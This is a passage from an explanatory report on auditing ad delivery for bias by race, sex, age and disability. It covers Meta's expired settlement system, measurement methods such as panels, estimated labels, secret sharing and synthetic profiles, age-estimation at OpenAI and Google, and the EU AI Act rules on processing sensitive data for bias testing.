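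The settlement gave the court authority over Meta's system only until 27 June 2026. Unless the parties agreed to an extension, Meta's duty to run the system and submit it for review ended that day. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension or said whether the system is still running.

Public reporting seems to have stopped much earlier. The settlement required a compliance report every four months, but the Justice Department's case page lists none after December 2024. That page and the Justice Department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* both date from January 2025. Meta may have kept submitting reports that the government didn't publish.

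Meta's targeting restrictions outlasted the settlement. In May 2026, its developer guide still fixed the age range for US housing, job and financial ads at 18 to 65+ and barred lookalike audiences. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker of company policies, recorded almost no change to Meta's help page on these ads between 28 June and 1 August, and the ad category still existed in September. But these restrictions date from the 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance and govern who is eligible to see an ad, so they don't show whether Meta still corrects delivery.

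An outsider could check whether the system still works by repeating the paired test, which costs $40 per pair of ads. If declaring an ad as housing no longer narrows the racial gap, Meta has probably switched the system off or weakened it.

While it was in force, the settlement also barred the government from bringing another Fair Housing Act case against Meta over the same allegations. That restriction has expired too, but a new federal case seems unlikely while the government is retreating from disparate-impact enforcement.

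### Why the system leaves out disability and age

The Justice Department's complaint alleged discrimination on seven grounds, including disability, but the system and its targets cover only sex and estimated race. For disability, the settlement stops Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options that describe disabled people or appear to be associated with them, but it does not require Meta to correct an audience that leaves disabled people out.

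Meta could measure variance by sex because users state their sex in their profiles, and by race because it had a method of estimating race. It had no similar source for disability. The system needs a rough estimate of how many of an ad's impressions went to disabled people, both to measure the gap and to train the controller, but it doesn't need a label on each viewer.

Meta could use birth dates to calculate an ad's variance by age bracket with the same formula, but the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover age, so the settlement gave it no reason to. When Meta voluntarily extended the correction to job ads, it still covered only sex and race, even though US law protects older workers.

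Adding disability to the current targets would achieve little even if Meta had perfect records, because an ad could exclude such a small group completely and still pass. A target relative to the group's size would catch this. For example, if disabled people made up 6% of the eligible audience, they might have to receive at least 4.8% of the ad's impressions. With 1,000 impressions, that minimum would be 48, only 12 fewer than a proportional share, so small errors in identifying disabled viewers could decide whether an ad passed.

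## Measuring age and disability without records of them

To show that an ad system doesn't keep ads from disabled people, someone has to know the disability status of at least some users. A platform without records can ask users or guess from their behaviour. But many people would rather not be on a list of disabled users, and guessing requires the inference that the platform was trying to avoid.

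The argument for collecting the trait anyway is that unequal ad delivery is hard to detect without it. People who never saw a job ad can't complain about missing it, and a platform with no records can truthfully say that it has no evidence of a gap. Its embeddings may still contain enough information to sort people by disability, and refusing to collect labels would then keep the company from finding out about the sorting without protecting users from it. EU lawmakers accepted part of this argument in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. Its preamble treats finding and correcting bias as a substantial public interest.

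The argument against such a list is that it can be used for other purposes. A hacker can steal it, a court can order the company to hand it over, and later managers can decide to sell ads with it. Many disabled people have not told their employer, or even their family, about their disability. Guessing also harms people whom the company wrongly marks as disabled, since they can't correct an entry they don't know about. In January 2026, according to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that companies process sensitive data to test for bias only where strictly necessary, within a clearly defined scope.

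Compromise is possible because a test needs labels only for a sample. If a platform with 100 million users asks 20,000 of them about disability, the other 99.98% stay unlabelled. An advertiser who wanted to target disabled people, by contrast, would need a label or a guess for everyone.

### Panels, estimates, encrypted totals and test profiles

| Source of evidence | What someone learns about individuals | What it can show | Main weakness |
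|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer panel | Volunteers' traits and the ads they saw | A gap among the volunteers | Volunteers may differ from other users |
| Estimated labels | A guess about each user | A rough gap across the whole audience | The errors may be related to who sees the ad |
| Encrypted or noisy totals | Very little, if the safeguards work | The same gap as the labels behind the totals | Outsiders can't easily check the labels |
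| Matched synthetic profiles | Nothing about real people | That a particular sign changes the ads | Real users may show different signs |

Chen and colleagues studied Facebook ads recorded by a panel of Australian volunteers. A plugin recorded the ads, so the researchers didn't have to trust Facebook's own figures, but the volunteers' party preferences differed greatly from the population's. A volunteer panel used to measure disability would probably include too few people who keep their condition private.

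A panel is also too small to test most single ads. Suppose it has 2,000 members, of whom 100 are disabled, and an insurance ad reaches 2% of other users but only 1% of disabled ones. On average, one disabled member would see the ad instead of two, a difference that chance could easily produce. Over 200 similar ads, the disabled members would together see about 200 ads instead of 400, a difference that chance would be unlikely to produce. A panel can therefore reveal a pattern across insurance advertising even when it can't show whether one insurer's ad was skewed.

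Estimated labels cover far more people. Meta estimates race for its housing ads with a method that Imana and colleagues identify as Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. This method combines US census figures on the racial make-up of each common surname and each area. Suppose that equal numbers of Black and white people share Omar's surname, and that a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in his zip code. If we ignore other groups, his surname alone gives odds of 1 to 1 that he is Black, and his zip code raises them to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

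An analyst can add up these probabilities without deciding what race anyone is. If an ad reaches 100 people with Omar's surname and zip code, the method counts 75 of them as Black and 25 as white. These counts are about right if the ad reached people in that group regardless of race. But if it reached only white people in the group, the method would still count 75 as Black, so it can't detect racial skew among people with the same surname and zip code.

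Two of Meta's shortcuts would also cause problems in measuring disability. Meta estimates each ad's eligible audience from a sample, with a target size of 6,000 users. If 1% of users had a particular condition, the sample would contain about 60 of them. Meta also leaves out impressions on people of unknown gender when it measures variance by sex. Leaving out everyone whose disability status is unknown would remove almost the whole audience.

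### Counting people without seeing their answers

Encryption can reduce the privacy risk to people on a panel. In July 2022, Meta announced a survey asking some US Instagram users about their race. The polling company YouGov would run it, and several research institutions would hold encrypted pieces of the answers so that Meta would see only results for groups.

Four people have seen an ad, and an analyst wants to know how many are disabled. In a simple version of the technique, called secret sharing, each person's device turns the answer into 1 for yes or 0 for no. It then picks a random number for one organisation and a second number for another, chosen so that the last two digits of their sum give the answer.

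| Person | Answer | First organisation receives | Second organisation receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0 | 55 | 45 |
| Walter | 1 | 9 | 92 |
| Priya | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Omar | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Last two digits of the total | | 83 | 19 |

Each organisation sees only random-looking numbers. Adding 83 and 19 gives 102, and its last two digits, 02, show that two of the four are disabled. But if the organisations compared their lists, they could work out everyone's answer.

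A total can also reveal whether a particular person is disabled. If a group's count of disabled people is two with Walter included and one without him, he must be disabled. Adding random noise to the totals, as Meta's system does, prevents this, but it distorts small counts proportionally more. The target suggested earlier would guarantee disabled people 48 impressions, and noise that typically shifts a count by 5 would change that figure by about a tenth.

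These safeguards also make the result harder for outsiders to check. Meta proposed and pays the firm that reviewed its housing ad figures, although the Justice Department had to approve the choice. Imana and colleagues point out that the privacy protections on the data made the reviewer's work less accurate and harder to verify. Encrypting a person's answer doesn't prove that the answer was true or that the company counted the right impressions.

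### Testing with invented people

A synthetic profile avoids the problem because it doesn't belong to a real person. A tester could create two accounts that ask ChatGPT the same questions about a weekend in Lisbon, at the same times and from the same city, except that one also asks for step-free access. Since rival bids vary, the tester would repeat this with hundreds of pairs, choosing at random which account in each pair asks for step-free access. If the accounts that ask for it see the insurance ad less often, the request caused the difference.

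Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for children, used invented people to test whether ChatGPT recognises teenagers. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* covers tests from July to September 2026, some on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes how testers spent a week sending about 1,000 prompts that mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies took this into account, but the accounts never switched to the teen version.

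The chatbot could use the stated age in a reply even though the system that assigns the teen version did not act on it. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) also found that chatbots can estimate a user's age but take no action when they identify a child. A test of what a model can infer may therefore be weak evidence of what the product does.

In the test, strong signs of youth over seven days didn't trigger the switch. This doesn't show how many real teenagers the system misses, because their accounts may have months of history and usage patterns that follow the school day. Tests of ad targeting have the same limit. A difference in the ads shown to matched accounts is good evidence that the system reacts to a sign, but finding no difference may only mean that the tester chose the wrong sign.

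### What wrong labels do to the result

Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 users are disabled, and an ad reaches 30% of them and 40% of everyone else, a true gap of 10 percentage points. An estimated disability label marks 60% of disabled users (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the others unmarked (its specificity). Within each true group, correctly and incorrectly labeled users are equally likely to see the ad.

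| | Disabled | Not disabled | Share who see the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as disabled | 3,000 | 4,750 | 36.1% |
| Not marked | 2,000 | 90,250 | 39.8% |

The measured gap is only about 3.7 points, because most of the people marked as disabled are not. A company that investigates only gaps above 5 points would pass this ad. The general formula is:

Measured gap = true gap × (PPV + NPV − 1)

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people marked as disabled who are disabled, here 39%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unmarked people who are not disabled, here 98%. The multiplier is therefore about 0.37.

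An analyst can recover the true gap by dividing 3.7 by 0.37, but only if they know the label's error rates. If its specificity were 90% instead of 95%, the multiplier would fall to 0.22, and a measured gap of 3.7 points would mean a true gap of about 17. To learn the error rates, the company needs some people whose disability status it knows. A small panel of volunteers could be enough, provided the label is as accurate for other users as it is for them.

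The formula fails when the label's errors are related to who sees the ad. In the earlier example, the insurance ad reached everyone except the 230 users with all three signals (captions, step-free routes and grocery deliveries), and the true gap was under 3 points. If an auditor had used those same three signals to label people as disabled, the ad would have reached every user except those labeled disabled. The measured gap would be 100 points, and the formula would raise it to an impossible 186.

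A different label could hide the problem. If it marked 1,000 disabled people who bought hearing aids, and none of them were among the 230, disabled people would seem to miss the ad slightly less often than others. Labels based on behaviour are especially prone to both mistakes because the relevance model also uses behaviour. People's own survey answers are safer, as long as the survey is separate from the ad system.

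### Estimating age to protect children

Platforms already guess age on a large scale because of laws meant to protect children. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026) describes laws in the UK, the EU, Australia and many US states that require some services to restrict content or change features for younger users.

The main EU rule for ads is Article 28(2) of the Digital Services Act. It bars platforms from showing ads based on profiling when they are "aware with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, according to the text on EdLaw, an online collection of laws. Article 28(3) adds that platforms don't have to process extra personal data to find out. *DSA*, an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, argues that the ban still implies some way of verifying or at least estimating age.

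The two paragraphs are in tension. A platform that runs an age model may become reasonably certain that some users are children, when it might otherwise have stayed unaware. Other duties limit how far a platform can rely on being unaware. Article 28(1) requires platforms to protect minors in general, and the European Commission published guidelines on it in July 2025, according to Freshfields' *The European Commission Finalises Guidelines on the Protection of Minors* (2025).

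ChatGPT's age model uses the age a user gives, how long the account has existed, when and how the user uses ChatGPT, and the general topics they discuss, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* and its other help pages. If the model estimates that someone is under 18, the account gets the ad-free teen version. OpenAI defaults to the safer version when it is unsure, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Adults can correct a mistake by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona.

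Google estimates users' ages from signals such as what they search for and which kinds of YouTube video they watch. Brooks (2025) explains in *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* that Google turns off personalised ads and restricts some categories of ad for users it identifies as under 18. YouTube applies its age-estimation model whatever birth date is on the account.

Neither company appears to have published error rates. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT's model classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version but gives no rate for that error.

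The 12% figure is hard to judge without the share of adults wrongly flagged as minors, because a model can catch more minors by flagging more adults. Suppose a service has 9 million adults and 1 million minors. A model that misses 12% of the minors would treat 120,000 of them as adults. If it also flagged 5% of the adults, it would put 450,000 of them in the teen version, where they would make up about a third of users.

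Behavioural signals also can't establish a new user's age on first contact, so Rescorla and colleagues consider them better as a backup than as the main check. They also find that age estimates from a photo of someone's face are unreliable for people close to the age limit.

These models don't help much with Walter because they only estimate whether someone is over or under 18. To check whether an ad reaches people over 55, a platform would do better to use the ages people gave when they signed up. A 61-year-old has little reason to lie about their age, unlike children, who have an obvious reason to claim to be older.

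### Keeping the age estimate out of ad choice

An age estimate made to protect children can't stay out of the ad system entirely, because it determines who sees ads at all. A company could give the ad system only a yes or no answer and keep the underlying score, such as a 97% chance of being an adult, in a separate system. Without that separation, a relevance model could learn that adults with scores near 60% tend to be students and show them different ads.

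OpenAI has not clearly promised to keep age-check data separate from advertising. Its help page says it uses the birth date or age estimate from Persona only as its privacy policy describes, which doesn't in itself rule out using that information to choose ads for adults. The question also applies to Google. Kiplinger's *YouTube AI Age Verification* argues that users need to know whether their age-check data are kept out of advertising and profiling.

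An auditor with access to the system could test this directly by changing only the age score in an adult's record, from 97% to 60%, and checking whether the estimated click rates for any ads change. If none do across a large sample of users, the relevance model isn't using the score.

Even then, the model could sort people by age. OpenAI uses the topics people discuss both to predict age and to choose ads. A question about university halls is a clue to age, and the ad relevance model can learn from it without receiving the age estimate. Excluding minors also affects the training data. If ChatGPT wrongly treats some 20-year-olds as minors, the data will include fewer 20-year-olds than it should, and the relevance model may predict their clicks less accurately.

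### Why disability is harder

Everyone has an age, and it changes predictably. Disability is harder to measure because it includes conditions as different as blindness, depression, multiple sclerosis and chronic pain, and some come and go. Even official estimates differ. About 13% of the US population is disabled according to the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, compared with more than a quarter of adults according to a telephone survey for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

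A company that treats disabled people as one group can miss large differences among them. Suppose a test includes equal numbers of deaf and blind users, and an ad reaches 50% of the deaf users, 30% of the blind users and 40% of everyone else. The deaf and blind users together average 40%, so the test shows no gap. Testing each condition separately would reveal the differences but would require a much larger sample.

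There is also no equivalent of the surname method for disability, because surnames give no useful information about it and few zip codes would change the odds much. Using a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud, is a strong sign of blindness or low vision. But a platform may not be able to detect it, and it wouldn't identify someone with depression or chronic pain.

That leaves behaviour, which can reveal signs of disability. In a small 2016 study of 42 people with early Parkinson's disease and 43 healthy people, Luca Giancardo and colleagues measured how long they held down each key while typing. Given one person from each group, their method ranked the two correctly 81% of the time. In 2018, Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues studied the Facebook posts of 683 hospital patients who had agreed to share their posts and medical records. Using posts written before any recorded diagnosis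 of depression, their method correctly ranked a patient with depression and one without 69% of the time.

In the largest of these studies, in 2018, Ryen White, Murali Doraiswamy and Eric Horvitz trained models on the search logs of more than 31 million people, which included cursor movements. The models could flag people as having Parkinson's using a strict or a lenient threshold. The first two columns of the table give the models' results. The other two are calculated by assuming that 0.3% of users have the disease and that the label's errors are unrelated to who sees the ad.

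| People without Parkinson's whom the model flags | People with Parkinson's whom it flags | Share of flagged people who have it | How a true 10-point gap would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.1% | 2% | 0.2 points |
| 1% | 42.0% | 11% | 1.1 points |
| 0.1% | 34.6% | 51% | 5.1 points |

The strictest version would give a usable estimate, although it misses about two-thirds of the people with the disease. The lenient version identifies most of them but flags so many others that a large gap would almost disappear from the estimate. Both would also use the kind of behaviour ad systems learn from, so their errors may well be related to who sees the ad. The researchers identified Parkinson's cases from people's searches rather than medical records, so the labels are also somewhat uncertain.

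Current models would probably be more accurate, but that would make the privacy problem worse. A company that built a good detector of early Parkinson's to check its ads might learn of a user's illness before the user did.

### What EU law allows

Until 2026, the AI Act's permission to process sensitive data for bias testing covered only providers of high-risk AI systems. The amending regulation extends it to companies that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This permission is separate from the proposed exception for leftover sensitive data mentioned earlier.

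The processing must be strictly necessary to find or correct bias that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 4a of the amended Act also sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The company limits reuse of the sensitive data and protects them with up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
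- It controls and documents who has access.
- It does not transfer the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

These conditions apply to a test for disability, which normally involves health data, but not to one that uses only birth dates. A company may first have to explain why a test with synthetic profiles wouldn't be enough. The ban on access by others protects users but makes it difficult for an outside auditor to check the labels. It's unclear whether sending encrypted pieces of an answer to two organisations would count as a transfer. Because companies constantly retrain ad models, a company that deletes its labels after fixing one problem would have to collect new ones to find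 the next.

The digital rights group EDRi objects to the change, and its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists the processing of sensitive data among the areas where the amendment weakens or complicates safeguards. The amendment applies the same six conditions to the newly covered companies as to providers of high-risk systems. But far more companies can now use the permission, so regulators will have more companies to watch.

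The permission comes with a duty to look for bias only when the system is high-risk. The AI Act classes systems intended for placing targeted job ads as high-risk, and their providers will have to examine their data for bias from December 2027. A platform might argue that its general ad system isn't intended for that purpose. Article 4a explicitly creates no obligation to test other AI systems, so a platform can comply with it without checking whether its insurance ads reach disabled people.
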